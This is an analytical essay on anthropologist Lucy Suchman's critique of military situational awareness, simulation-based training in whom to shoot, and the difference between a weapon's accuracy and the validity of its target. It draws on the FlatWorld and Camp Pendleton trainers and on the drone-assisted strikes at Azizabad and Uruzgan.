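# Lucy Suchman on situational awareness, targeting and claims of accuracy in war

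## Situational awareness and Suchman's objection to it

Lucy Suchman is an anthropologist of technology who since about 2012 has studied how the United States military and its allies decide whom to kill. Much of her argument starts from situational awareness, the military and psychological term for perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. Military analysts treat it as a condition of lawful killing, because a soldier who doesn't understand the situation cannot tell a fighter from a civilian. Suchman takes that requirement seriously, but she objects to the assumption behind it that people are already sorted into fighters and civilians and the soldier only has to see clearly which they are.

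Suchman came to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) as a doctoral student in anthropology, immersed in studies of face-to-face interaction, as she recalls in *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (2021). She stayed for twenty years. Her first book, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), came out of that work. In it she argues that people use a plan as one of several resources for working out what to do in their circumstances, rather than carrying it out the way a computer runs a program. She then moved to Lancaster University in England, where she is now professor emerita, according to the biographical note to *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021). Her field is science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technologies. She began studying warfare late, having deliberately avoided military worlds, although in 1983 she co-wrote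 a critique of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme that promised AI-based systems to the US armed services. In *Anthropological investigations of MIME-NET* (2012), a post on CASTAC's blog for anthropologists of science and computing, she attributed the change to distress at armed drones and at the arming of robots by companies such as iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Situational awareness was the "tether" that connected her earlier research to the concerns of soldiers.

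### Whom a soldier may attack

Under the principle of distinction in the laws of war, soldiers may direct attacks at combatants but never at civilians. The principle applies to all parties in an armed conflict, whoever began it. An attacker may target regular enemy soldiers because of their status, even when they pose no immediate threat, such as when they are asleep in their barracks. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Much of the difficulty in wars against insurgents comes from this exception, because insurgents rarely wear uniforms. To apply the principle in practice, militaries require positive identification, which means that soldiers must establish that a person or object is a legitimate target before attacking.

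A threat is imminent when the danger is about to materialise. The idea comes from a different body of rules, the law on when a state may use force in self-defence at all, and US policy has used it as a ground for killing outside declared war zones. In her 2020 article *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman combines the two bodies of rules when she writes that killing "correctly" under the laws of war requires both distinction and the identification of an imminent threat. That is too strict for an ordinary battlefield, where a sleeping soldier can be a lawful target. This mistake does not affect her objection that the word "imminent" has lost its content in US counterterrorism. She argues that officials no longer need evidence that anyone is planning an attack, only surveillance that associates a person with a category of people they have already defined as a threat.

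Both tests depend on knowing who is who. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described the uncertainty in which commanders act, which later writers named the fog of war. Uniforms reduce this uncertainty a little. In Suchman's account, American operations in Vietnam showed how much modern warfare relied on uniforms to distinguish "them" from "us". Better communications have not obviously helped. In the CASTAC post, Suchman reported that military analysts themselves agreed that faster and noisier channels had increased the uncertainty they were meant to reduce.

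### From the cockpit to the theatre of war

The standard definition of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer who later became Chief Scientist of the US Air Force. Human factors is the study of how to fit machines and tasks to the people who use them, and its researchers often write "situation awareness". Endsley defined the term in 1988 as perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean and projecting their status in the near future. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues reprint this wording in *State-of-Science*, a review of the field.

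A driver on a residential street sees a ball roll out between two parked cars, which is perception. She realises that a child is probably chasing it, which is comprehension, and she expects the child to step into the road within a second or two, which is projection. She can fail at any level, by missing the ball, by seeing it and thinking nothing of it, or by thinking of the child but misjudging when the child will step out.

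Definitions from military aviation are slightly older, and they take the division between friend and enemy as given. *A Theory of Situation Assessment* reprints a 1982 definition by Tolk and Keether, which is about envisioning what "Red and Blue" aircraft, meaning enemy and friendly ones, are doing and will do. Another, from 1986, begins with the pilot's knowledge of where friendly and enemy aircraft are. This is reasonable for an air battle between two states, because the enemy's aircraft belong to another country's air force and the crew don't have to work out what makes an aircraft hostile.

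Military writers then greatly extended the idea. Suchman calls situational awareness a "scalable construct", because it can refer to one combatant's grasp of his immediate surroundings or to the geopolitical understanding on which planners base a strategy. Her main example is a 2001 article on drones by Major Brad Dostal. He wrote that units which do reconnaissance and find targets must provide an understanding of the environment "in all of its dimensions", and he listed political, cultural, economic and demographic factors alongside the military ones. Nobody can perceive a region's politics the way a driver perceives a ball, because somebody first has to decide which groups to distinguish and which facts about them matter. Suchman adds that planners have applied the psychology of the single soldier to entire networks of sensors, analysts and commanders, as though each network were a single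 observer.

Suchman uses these texts a little loosely. Dostal's term is "situational understanding", but in 2012 she presented his sentence as a definition of situational awareness. The version of Endsley's definition that she quotes also lacks the bounded "volume" and the "near future" of the 1988 original, so it sounds broader, though other people did most of the stretching.

### A situation that is already there

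Suchman (2015) described *Situational Awareness*, published in the journal *MediaTropes*, as an initial framing for research in progress. A German version, *Situationsbewusstsein* (2016), followed. She wrote about remotely controlled weapons, above all armed drones and weaponised robots, drawing on investigative journalism, military documents and the work of other critical scholars. These sources support an argument about assumptions better than one about the daily work of drone crews.

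Suchman attacks the assumption that a "situation" exists independently of the people observing it and that enough information will capture it completely. She had made this point in a 2013 lecture in Toronto, some of which went into the essay. Suchman (2016) writes in *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* that situational awareness rests on "recognition of that which is already there, already a threat or not one". On this view, the soldier's only problem is ignorance, and the remedy is always another sensor or a faster link.

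In her answer, Suchman borrows from Karen Barad, a theoretical physicist who became a feminist philosopher. In *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), Barad discusses experiments in quantum physics where the arrangement of the instruments affects what there is to find. Light behaves as a wave in one arrangement and as particles in another. Barad calls such an arrangement an apparatus, and the boundary it draws between things, or between the observer and the observed, a "cut". The observer is part of the apparatus.

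In war, this becomes what Suchman calls an apparatus of recognition, meaning the sensors, categories, people and procedures that together sort people into threats and non-threats. A drone's camera, a list of suspicious behaviours and the analyst who applies the list would all be parts of it. If a commander adds a behaviour to the list, different people count as the enemy, even though nobody on the ground has done anything new.

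It is not entirely clear how strong Suchman's claim is. On a modest reading, the means of observing influence whom soldiers classify as an enemy, so better cameras cannot correct a bad category. On a stronger reading, there is no fact about who is an enemy until some apparatus has sorted people into categories. Some of her sentences suggest the stronger reading, as when she asks readers to question whether the members of a category like "Islamic State militants" exist independently of the scheme that identifies them. But that reading would undermine her description of the 2010 American strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, as a tragic misrecognition, which requires that the victims were civilians whatever the people watching the screens took them for. The modest reading avoids this problem and is enough to support most of what she wants to say about targeting.

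It also has better evidence. Christiane Wilke studied how NATO officers saw civilians in the case of a 2009 air strike in Kunduz, Afghanistan. In her abstract, which the geographer Derek Gregory reproduces in Geographical Imaginations' *Tracking and targeting*, she reports that the images from the air could not fully determine what the officers would see, and that their assumptions about Afghanistan, threats and the gender of a civilian informed the words they used to code people and places as civilian or not. The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *A landscape of interferences*, similarly observes that members of a drone team who share the same high-resolution picture do not all see the same thing in it, and that they reach an interpretation through analysis and negotiation.

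### The "humans" in the caption

The essay's subtitle contains the phrase "deadly bioconvergence". Bioconvergence means the joining of bodies and machines, and the term came from the editors who commissioned the essay, Murray and Steinberg. In *Autopoiesis*, they explain that they made it the theme of a double issue and asked each contributor for a case study (Murray and Steinberg, 2015). The eleven contributions cover subjects as different as markets in human organs and high-frequency trading.

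In the Toronto lecture, Suchman traces her interest to a photograph in the *New York Times* of November 2010. According to the caption, soldiers operate some armed robots from consoles like those of video games, "helping to keep humans away from danger". Suchman asks who would not want that. But "humans" in the caption refers only to the operators and leaves out the people the robots' weapons will be aimed at, who are human too.

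Suchman uses "bioconvergence" to cover both groups, which she calls "twin forms" in a passage of the essay quoted by Geographical Imaginations. "Their" bodies enter the system as targets, while "our" bodies enter it as working parts, the eyes and hands that operate the weapon. Meanwhile, it becomes harder to say who in the long chain of operators, analysts and machines is acting. The abstract of the 2015 essay ties this to network-centric warfare, the practice of linking sensors, commanders and weapons through shared data. The military builds connections that let it strike from far away and tries to cut those that might bring the war too close to home.

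Suchman's concern is not distance alone. In the same lecture she cites Rachel Prentice's research on surgeons who operate through robotic instruments from across the room and report feeling more intimately engaged with the patient's body than before. Drone crews say something similar, and Gregory reports that they usually put their distance from the killing at eighteen inches, the distance from eye to screen. But this closeness is one-sided, and Gregory compares the drone pilot's view to that of a voyeur or a stalker.

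One newspaper caption is weak evidence, and whoever wrote it presumably meant soldiers. A defender of remote weapons could also reply that an operator who is in no danger has time to look again before firing, so protecting "our" bodies may protect some of theirs. Whether it does is an empirical question that can't be settled from a caption. But Suchman has identified an error in how safety is counted. Anyone who says that a weapon keeps people safe should count the people it is aimed at as well as the people behind it. Gregory later pressed a version of this point on scholars of drone warfare, directing attention away from the operators and towards the bodies that missiles hit on the ground, and Suchman wrote that he was right to do so.

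### A task force in Anbar

The most concrete support for her view of military knowledge comes from Jon Lindsay, who served on active duty with an American special operations task force in Anbar province, in western Iraq, in 2007 and 2008. He described its work in a journal issue on surveillance and targeting introduced by Suchman, Follis and Weber's *Tracking and Targeting* (2017). The unit's procedure was to "find, fix, and finish" alleged insurgents, which meant identifying a suspect, establishing where he was, and then capturing or killing him.

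According to Lindsay's abstract, reprinted by Geographical Imaginations, all this information processing reinforced a parochial view of the world that the unit had taken over from Naval Special Warfare, the Navy's commando community, rather than clarifying the political reality of the province. The unit concentrated on raids, or "direct action", when engaging with the local population was arguably the better course. Lindsay explains the result with the notion of "data friction". Friction usually means the labour of getting data from one place or format into another, but it also gives traction, as it does to a tyre. Handling data let the unit build up a representation of Anbar that amplified its own biases. People who specialise in raids look for information about people they can raid, and the resulting files make the province look like a place that needs raiding. Suchman likewise reads the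 case as a circuit that satisfied its own mandate to produce targets.

Lindsay describes one unit during one deployment, he was part of that unit, and he says only that raids were "arguably" the wrong approach. His finding is also about priorities, since a task force could capture exactly the insurgent it was looking for, night after night, and still misunderstand Anbar. Ordinary organisational bias, reinforced by a steady supply of data, is enough to produce this effect, so the explanation doesn't need quantum physics. The case therefore fits the modest reading of Suchman's claim well but does little to strengthen or weaken the stronger one.

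### What Endsley's model is for

Engineers use Endsley's model to design displays and automation and to train operators. She did not set out to describe how armies choose their enemies. The publication list of SA Technologies, the firm she founded, includes work on cockpits, anaesthesia, driving and the electricity grid. In most of these settings, the independently existing situation that Suchman distrusts is real. An aircraft has an airspeed and a patient has a blood pressure, whatever the pilot or the anaesthetist believes. But the list also includes work on battle command and on "combat identification", which means telling friend from foe.

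In 2015 Endsley answered her critics within human factors in an article called "Situation awareness misconceptions and misunderstandings". She argued that they had misread her model. It already contains a feedback loop, in which people act on the environment and look again, and it allows for goals and expectations that steer what they notice. She also insisted that awareness belongs to people, not to the screens that hold data.

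Many of her colleagues remained unpersuaded, and some of their doubts resemble Suchman's. Stanton and colleagues question the "ground truth" against which researchers score a person's awareness. Experts compress what they know, so the better their grasp of a situation, the less it resembles a point-by-point copy, and different accounts of one situation may each support excellent performance. People also change the situations they are in. Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, objects to treating mind and situation as two separate systems when they shape experience together as one. *Broken components versus broken systems* argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. The standard illustration is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the three tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why it had disconnected,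 what control inputs would steady the aircraft, or that they were in a stall and falling fast. Saying that the pilots lost awareness leaves out the earlier failure of the airspeed instruments.

These critics locate awareness in the wider system rather than in the individual's head. Suchman would agree with them on that, but they still want the system to be aware of more. That is plainly the right aim in a cockpit. A targeting network, however, could pass information perfectly among its members and still consistently apply a bad definition of the enemy. In Endsley's model, a soldier who mistakes a farmer for an insurgent has failed at comprehension. To judge that he has failed, the assessor needs a correct answer to compare with his, and in Endsley's best-known method of measurement that answer comes from a simulator. The experimenter freezes the exercise, blanks the screens, asks the participants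 what is happening and checks their replies against the state of the simulation. If one question is which figures are hostile, the designers of the exercise decided the answer beforehand.

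## How training simulations teach soldiers to recognise an enemy

Endsley's simulator tests what people notice in a scene against answers the designers already know. The US military also uses simulators to teach soldiers whom to shoot, and in *Configuring the Other* (2016), Suchman studies one of these, FlatWorld, which the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California developed between 2001 and 2007. The Army had set up the institute in 1999, with $45 million for its first five years, to bring techniques from Hollywood and the games industry into military training. In April 2012 Suchman asked FlatWorld's lead designer, Jarrell Pair, what had become of the project's archive. He had most of it, and four months later he sent her over 1,000 unclassified files, totalling three gigabytes.

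### A knock on the door

FlatWorld began as a single room in a warehouse. Paramount Studios built its walls and props, with help from the production designer of a *Star Trek* series. In a theatre, a flat is an upright panel of painted scenery. FlatWorld's "digital flats" were large screens showing computer graphics generated in real time. The designers placed them behind real doors and windows, so that a physical door opened onto a virtual town square. Speakers in the floor shook it when something exploded in the simulation. Users wore polarised glasses to see the scene in three dimensions, but they could walk around without a cabled headset. The designers called this mixture of physical and virtual "mixed reality".

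In a 2005 video, the lead designer, whom Suchman calls J, gives a tour of the room with a tablet in his hand. Calls to prayer and distant gunfire are audible before he opens the door. J explains that he is demonstrating the equipment rather than telling a story. A drone flies past one opening and reappears on the next screen. He raises the stress level, and a helicopter lands noisily in the street. J answers a knock at the door, and a masked gunman yells in Arabic and opens fire. J stands there impassively and makes him disappear with the tablet. The next knock is from an American soldier, "our hero", who has supposedly shot the gunman and now orders everyone out. J leaves by the back door, where Humvees are waiting. An Iraqi boy on a balcony waves, taunts him and throws virtual stones, and the sound of them bouncing comes from the floor.

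Suchman was disconcerted that J seemed indifferent to who these characters were. She is interested in their figuration, the way words, images or machines picture a person or thing, with the associations this carries. She draws three contrasts from the tour: "we" are real and "they" are virtual, "we" are Americans and "they" are Other (generally Arab, more specifically Iraqi and Afghan), and "we" are friends and "they" are enemies. The first contrast is less harmless than it looks. J is plainly a person and the gunman is plainly a projection, but the projection is only useful for training because it stands for people the soldier will meet later. Trainees are supposed to apply whatever they learn about the virtual locals to real ones.

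The boy with the stones complicates this a little, because he is Other and hostile, but presumably no instructor wants a soldier to shoot him. A trainer could say that such characters teach soldiers to distinguish "foreign" from "enemy". In the tour, however, the danger comes from locals and only Americans rescue anyone. Suchman also notes that no women fight on either side.

An earlier exercise at the institute had more sympathetic characters. In the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, set during the break-up of Yugoslavia, a lieutenant is on his way to help quell unrest in a town when an Army Humvee hits a civilian car. A small boy is badly injured, his mother is frantic beside him, and a television cameraman arrives. The lieutenant has to decide whether to split his force in order to fly the boy out. The designers gave only the mother an emotional model, because she was the one who "really needed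 to show emotion". But she could not hold her son, because the graphics software of the time rendered two touching bodies as overlapping edges. The designers reported this as a technical shortcoming. Suchman points out that the mother's distress was there to put pressure on the lieutenant. Making her more realistic would have made the exercise more effective without changing her role in the story.

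### The tomato factory at Camp Pendleton

The Marines used the FlatWorld idea in the Infantry Immersion Trainer, which opened in November 2007 in a former tomato-packing plant at Camp Pendleton, California. It covered 32,000 square feet and cost $2.5 million, according to the newspaper report *Marines unveil holographic technology for combat training* (Rogers, 2008). It contained a mock Iraqi town with alleys three people wide and one-room houses furnished with tea sets and wall hangings. Role players of Middle Eastern descent worked the market stalls, and projectors cast life-sized civilians and insurgents onto the walls. The Marines fired marking rounds, similar to paintballs, and sensors registered the hits.

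The trainer was meant to provide "stress inoculation", so that a Marine's first firefight would be no worse than his last simulation, and to improve decisions about when to fire. "There are more no-shoots than shoots," a senior officer told Rogers, who set the project against the background of Marines accused of murdering civilians in Iraq. Those cases are an awkward justification for the trainer. Practice in quick recognition addresses killings by mistake, but the Marines from Camp Pendleton who kidnapped and executed a grandfather in Hamdaniya in 2006 acted deliberately.

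Suchman's main source on how the trainer is used is *Full Immersion*, a short documentary made for the American public broadcaster PBS. (She dates the filming to September 2007, but the trainer had not opened by then, and the producer's post, *Digital Nation suits up* (McNally, 2009), suggests 2009.) Marines break down a door and fire many rounds, and the camera turns to a bullet-marked wall with a virtual woman in a headscarf on it, her eyes moving mechanically from side to side. Viewers see the two gunmen who had been beside her only in a later cut. In another run, a trainee shoots a woman. The operator says this was not a good one because they hit an innocent civilian, and that the instructors will tell the trainees they need "proper target identification".

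Private First Class Taylor Vena, a young Marine, admits on camera to shooting a civilian in the simulation. He explains that the person was standing too close to the insurgent and that he was firing left-handed, and he is glad it happened on a screen. The best argument for the trainer is that a Marine who makes this mistake at Camp Pendleton, where it kills nobody, may not make it in Afghanistan. But by his own account Vena knew which figure was the insurgent and hit the wrong one, so his problem was weapon accuracy, which a shooting range could also have shown him.

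Suchman answers the trainers by questioning the categories assumed in the exercise. The trainer's director, Tom Buscemi, says in the film that "we pop up women and children, the innocents, mixed in with the insurgents". Suchman cites Wilke's argument that using "women and children" as the standard picture of a civilian encourages soldiers to associate men of military age with combatants. A Marine could therefore get a perfect score by learning not to shoot children or people in headscarves, without learning how to recognise a male civilian. His score would show how well he agreed with the people who wrote the scenario. Suchman's reply would be weaker if many scenarios included harmless men. The town did have male role players, one of whom shakes a Marine's hand in the film, so the strength of her reply depends on how often a man who looked suspicious turned out to be harmless.

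The designers also described the trainer as a way to "significantly increase the tempo" at which a Marine observes, decides and acts, while improving his legal and moral judgement. Suchman sees a contradiction between these aims. The technology made it worse in one respect, as Dean, Milham and colleagues (2008) explain in *Challenges of Scenario Design in a Mixed-Reality Environment*. Marines learn to move around to get a better view of a person who is partly hidden, for instance behind a sofa. But a projected character has no volume, so a trainee who did this saw the edge of the sofa meeting the wall. He learned nothing more about the character by looking again, as a soldier in doubt should.

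Suchman also notes that the Marines in the film had trained in an Iraqi set although they were about to deploy to Afghanistan. The Marine Corps had dealt with this long before her article appeared in 2016. Boothe (2010) reports in *Afghan conflict prompts change to combat simulator* that the Corps rebuilt the set that spring as the Afghan village of Now Zad. Later that year it opened a 120,000-square-foot extension costing $30 million, according to KPBS's *New Addition To Pendleton Training Facility* (2010). Suchman's objection to the categories doesn't depend on the scenery, which was easy to correct.

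### What the 2008 assessment measured

Suchman correctly writes that a formal assessment rated the trainer most highly for applying the rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force, and for "escalation of force", the graduated steps they take before shooting. However, the ratings were the trainees' opinions. In December 2007 Dean and colleagues, including Buscemi, gave questionnaires to two units that had just gone through the building, an infantry unit back from Iraq and a team that had not yet deployed together. The units scored the trainer's usefulness for eight objectives on a scale from one to five, and the objective that combined these two skills scored highest.

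The next day an expert walked through the building and judged whether it contained the cues each objective required. In this assessment the same objective came fifth of eight, with 16 of 21 cues usable, or 76 per cent. Room clearing scored 88 per cent. Observation on patrol scored only 59 per cent, partly because the streets didn't have enough rubbish for Marines to practise spotting what was out of place.

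Neither exercise recorded whether anyone made better decisions about shooting, in the building or later in Iraq. Suchman has no evidence of this either. She says her account rests on documents rather than time spent with the project, so she can describe what the designers showed trainees but not what the trainees learned from it. Lai and Sharpe, by contrast, examined how trainee tank operators experienced their simulators. To find out whether the Camp Pendleton trainer improved decisions about shooting, researchers would have to compare Marines who had used it with similar Marines who had not, and test both groups on scenes that included unthreatening men as well as women and children.

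### Butler and the making of an enemy

Suchman argues more broadly that training helps to produce the enemy whom soldiers are supposedly learning to recognise. She adapts this idea from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued in *Bodies That Matter* (1993) that norms about what men and women are pressure bodies to conform through constant repetition, so sex is not just a fact about bodies which society then interprets. Butler calls this repetition reiteration, and argues that it has to continue because bodies never fully conform.

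Suchman applies Butler's account of sex to "the enemy". A soldier needs an enemy to be a soldier, so the category helps hold the military together. It has to be continually remade, and every exercise in which a scarfed gunman comes to the door repeats it. Suchman therefore asks readers to think of training as "itself productive of the entities to be recognized". Like Butler, she finds some hope in this, because people can change a category that they have to keep repeating.

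Like Suchman's account of the apparatus of recognition, this claim has a modest and a strong reading. On the modest reading, repeated training shapes whom soldiers perceive as a threat. This is plausible and close to what the designers hoped for, since they built the trainer to instil quick responses. But Suchman leans towards the strong reading when she writes that it "should be impossible" to think of the enemy except as the effect of such practices.

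The strong reading has the same problem here as it did with Uruzgan. In her 2013 Toronto lecture, where she first presented the argument from Butler, Suchman also described the testimony of Rafiq Rahman, a Pakistani schoolteacher whose 67-year-old mother died in a drone strike while picking okra. She cited a UN estimate that drones had killed at least 400 civilians in Pakistan since 2004. She offered these cases as evidence against American claims of precision, but they can be evidence of that only if the drone crews' classifications could be wrong.

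Someone sympathetic to Suchman could answer that "civilian" and "combatant" are legal categories, which people invented. People also invented money, and there are still facts about who owes what to whom. A man belongs to the Taliban because of what he and the Taliban do, whatever an American Marine sees in a doorway. This makes membership socially constructed enough for Suchman's purposes, and the Marine can still be mistaken about it. By contrast, Chandler argues in *A Drone Manifesto*, from the same journal issue, that critics who count the victims as civilians, whose lives "we" must protect, repeat the division between "us" and "them" that they oppose. Perhaps they do, but without the count it is hard to say what went wrong in a strike.

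### Azizabad

Suchman compares the simulations with a real operation in Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan. On the night of 21 August 2008, American and Afghan troops went there to capture or kill a Taliban commander, Mullah Sadiq. They came under fire and called in a gunship, and a drone dropped a 500-pound bomb. She writes that the scenario "reads like something out of the IIT", the Camp Pendleton trainer.

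The first American investigation found that the force had killed 30 to 35 Taliban and five to seven civilians, and U.S. Air Forces Central announced that the dead apparently included Sadiq. A few days after the raid, a man whose voice reporters recognised as Sadiq's rang a radio station to say that he was alive and had not been in the village. The UN mission in Afghanistan interviewed residents and reported in *Special Representative Kai Eide on civilian casualties caused by military operations* (2008) that about 90 civilians had died: 60 children, 15 women and 15 men. The Afghan government also put the number at about 90.

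Suchman says that the coalition eventually had to reopen its investigation, "confirming the larger number of civilian deaths", which a reader would take to mean 90. But the second investigation, under Brigadier General Michael Callan, counted 33 civilians and 22 militants. It explicitly rejected the figure of 90, as CBS News reported in *U.S. Ups Afghan Civilian Death Toll*. The Americans now acknowledged several times as many civilian deaths as before, but only about a third of the UN's figure.

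It then became even harder to say who the men were. In 2010 a U.S. Senate committee reported that the host of the meeting, a local warlord, was Sadiq's uncle and also supplied armed guards to a security company protecting an American-funded project at the nearby airbase. The raid killed him and seven of his men who worked as guards. The troops found anti-tank mines and the company's uniforms in the compound. Some Afghan officials and company staff believed that a rival warlord had given the Americans false information. Callan dismissed this, but an Afghan court sentenced the rival to death for giving the false information. The verdict was later overturned.

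In the Azizabad case, a man on an American subcontractor's payroll was hosting a Taliban commander, so he could hardly be described as simply a friend or an enemy. The case supports Suchman's distrust of that choice better than she could show from the press reports she used.

The raid, however, is evidence about simulation only by analogy. Suchman does not show that any of the troops had trained in FlatWorld or at Camp Pendleton, and an exercise in clearing rooms is poor preparation for directing a gunship. The closest link is how the Americans counted the bodies. Human Rights Watch (2009) criticised Callan's team for assuming that almost all the men who died were insurgents, although eight of the civilians the team counted were men. Buscemi's list of "the innocents" also left out men. This habit of overlooking male civilians was evidently common well outside the trainer, so even if Marines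 picked it up there, they may have first learned it elsewhere.

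## The accuracy of a weapon and the validity of its target

The argument over Azizabad was about who had died there, not about whether the aircraft had hit what they aimed at. Suchman builds her 2020 article on this difference. Its larger subject is Project Maven, the Pentagon's machine-learning programme for surveillance data, but its central argument applies to any weapon. It has four steps:

1. To call a weapon accurate is to say how reliably it strikes the target it was given.
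2. Whether a killing is legitimate depends on whether that person or thing was a legitimate target in the first place.
3. A more accurate weapon does nothing to correct a bad choice of target.
4. So the accuracy of a weapon does not show that its users kill lawfully, or that they can tell fighters from civilians.

Some invented numbers illustrate the third step. Suppose that 95 per cent of strikes hit their target, that 60 per cent of targets are valid, and that the two are independent. Then 57 per cent of strikes (0.95 × 0.60) hit a valid target. Perfectly accurate weapons would raise this only to 60 per cent, and would also raise the share of strikes that hit an invalid target from 38 to 40 per cent. With the original weapons, choosing valid targets 80 per cent of the time would raise the share of strikes that hit a valid target to 76 per cent.

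The numbers leave out bystanders. A missile that hits its intended target may spare the family next door, and the laws of war forbid weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. Accuracy is therefore necessary for discriminating between fighters and civilians. Suchman concludes only that it is not enough, which is hard to fault logically.

A defender of drones would dispute the assumption that a weapon's accuracy is independent of the validity of its target. A drone carries a camera as well as missiles, and a crew that can watch for hours may choose its targets better. Suchman quotes a 2012 speech by John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who began with the drone's ability to hit a military objective precisely and concluded that arguably no earlier weapon had made it easier to tell a terrorist from innocent civilians. Brennan made exactly the mistake Suchman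 describes if he was thinking of the missile. A more charitable reading is that he was thinking of the camera, in which case he made a factual claim that needs evidence about who the drones killed.

### Missiles, software and the rising moon

The "reinvention" in Suchman's title refers to *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of inertial guidance, which calculates a nuclear missile's position from gyroscopes and accelerometers, without any outside signal. Nobody could test such a missile under the conditions of a nuclear war, so American engineers fired test missiles across the Pacific and inferred from those flights how accurate the missiles would be on a flight to the Soviet Union. The resulting figures depended on judgements about whether a test flight could represent a wartime one. In Suchman's summary, MacKenzie wanted to "uninvent" accuracy by showing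 how much work and uncertainty went into making it look like a plain fact.

The parallel with MacKenzie is looser than the title suggests. He questioned whether missiles would hit their targets, whereas Suchman is willing to grant that drones do. The missiles he studied were also aimed at military installations, and a missile silo is easier to recognise than an insurgent without a uniform.

Suchman's other, closer precedent is computer scientists' criticism in the 1980s of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. She cites David Parnas and Brian Cantwell Smith, her co-author on the 1983 critique of military computing. They distinguished between whether a program meets its specification, which engineers can sometimes prove, and whether the specification is right about the world, which no proof about the program can establish. Smith's best-known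 example is the early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 when its radar picked up the rising moon. The radar had detected a real object, but its designers had not allowed for the moon. Likewise, a helicopter crew that destroys the convoy it was ordered to destroy has met its specification, regardless of who was in it.

The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou made the point about drones before Suchman did, in *A Theory of the Drone*. Suchman credits him in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), the text of a talk, in nearly the same words she had used in 2020, when she did not credit him for it. Chamayou compares the claim to saying that a guillotine can tell the guilty from the innocent because its blade cuts so precisely.

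### Four hours over Uruzgan

The American strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010 suggests that hours of watching do not necessarily lead to better choices of target. At about three in the morning, a special forces team landed with Afghan soldiers and police at the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted, and intercepted radio messages called fighters to gather for an attack. A gunship crew noticed vehicles driving in the dark some kilometres away. A Predator drone crew in Nevada then followed the vehicles for almost four hours, while image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video. Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs much of the morning from the files of the military's inquiry.

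At 5:34 the drone's pilot and the sensor operator, who works the camera, thought they saw a man with a rifle. The crew began calling the passengers "MAMs" (military-age males). Two minutes later the screeners reported a child. The sensor operator doubted that Afghans would have children out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot told the ground team about "possible children", although the screeners had not used the word "possible". About two hours later the crew told the ground team that there was only one adolescent, and the team's air controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

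Almost everything the passengers did made them look more hostile to the crew. The crew interpreted what looked like a scuffle beside a truck as the "potential use of human shields". When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, the sensor operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban. When they got out without rifles, the crew assumed they had left them in the vehicles.

Then two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west. The vehicles might have been leaving, but the crew and the air controller also considered that they might be "flanking", or circling round to attack from the side. A screener wrote that they were too far from the troops for that, but the drone crew never passed her message on. When an investigator later asked the air controller whether the convoy could have done anything to avoid the strike, he answered that it could have "travelled north".

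At the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, watched the video and saw no hostile act or intent. He advised against a strike, and the officers there agreed to have helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. The ground commander in Khod did not know about this plan. He believed the convoy was about to finish encircling his men, and two helicopters attacked on his authority at 8:46, destroying all three vehicles. According to Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, the passengers were unarmed Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted. They had chosen to travel together and in the dark for safety.

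Suchman puts the dead at 23. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives "up to 23" killed and 12 injured. Holder reports that the military's investigations found as many as 16 dead and that most early news reports said 27. None of these accounts identifies any of the dead as insurgents.

The case fits Suchman's argument very well. The helicopters destroyed what the commander wanted destroyed, and a better missile would have saved nobody in the vehicles. The case fits less well with a claim Suchman takes from the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, that more accurate vision is unlikely to prevent mistakes when the watchers already feel that the bodies on the screen are dangerous. The drone crew behaved as Wilcox would expect, but the screeners and Cowan looked at the same pictures and came much closer to the truth. Cowan also described the video as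 "fairly poor", and the screeners counted no women in a group that included several. Better information can sometimes correct a bad choice of target. A sharper camera might have shown the screeners the women, and if crews had been required to pass on every doubt, those doubts might have reached the commander in time.

### What the crew meant by "Killchain!"

The *Los Angeles Times* obtained a transcript of the crew's words under the Freedom of Information Act, and *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) made it public. Many writers have since quoted it as a view into the American drone programme as a whole. Alexander Holder objects to this as an ethnomethodologist. Ethnomethodology is the study of the practical methods people use to make sense of what they are doing together, and Suchman's early research belongs to the same tradition.

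His best example is a remark made a minute before the strike, when the sensor operator told the crew's intelligence coordinator, "Remember, Killchain!" A safety observer who had been in the room told investigators that crews typed "kill chain" into the military's online chat room to tell everybody else to stop posting unnecessary messages, and that the sensor operator was teasing a junior colleague about remembering to do so. In military writing, the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it, and the journalist Andrew Cockburn took the remark as a reminder to concentrate on the task at hand. But the coordinator had no part in aiming missiles, and the helicopters were to strike first anyway.

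Holder also describes how the military made the transcript by combining the crew's intercom with their radio traffic. It contains everything the crew said and heard, but the air controller appears only when he is speaking to them, and the commander who authorised the strike is largely missing. Holder cites an estimate that running a Predator for 24 hours takes about 210 people. A reader who sees the whole operation through four or five of them will tend to blame those few. The military's second investigation concluded that the first had overstated the crew's role.

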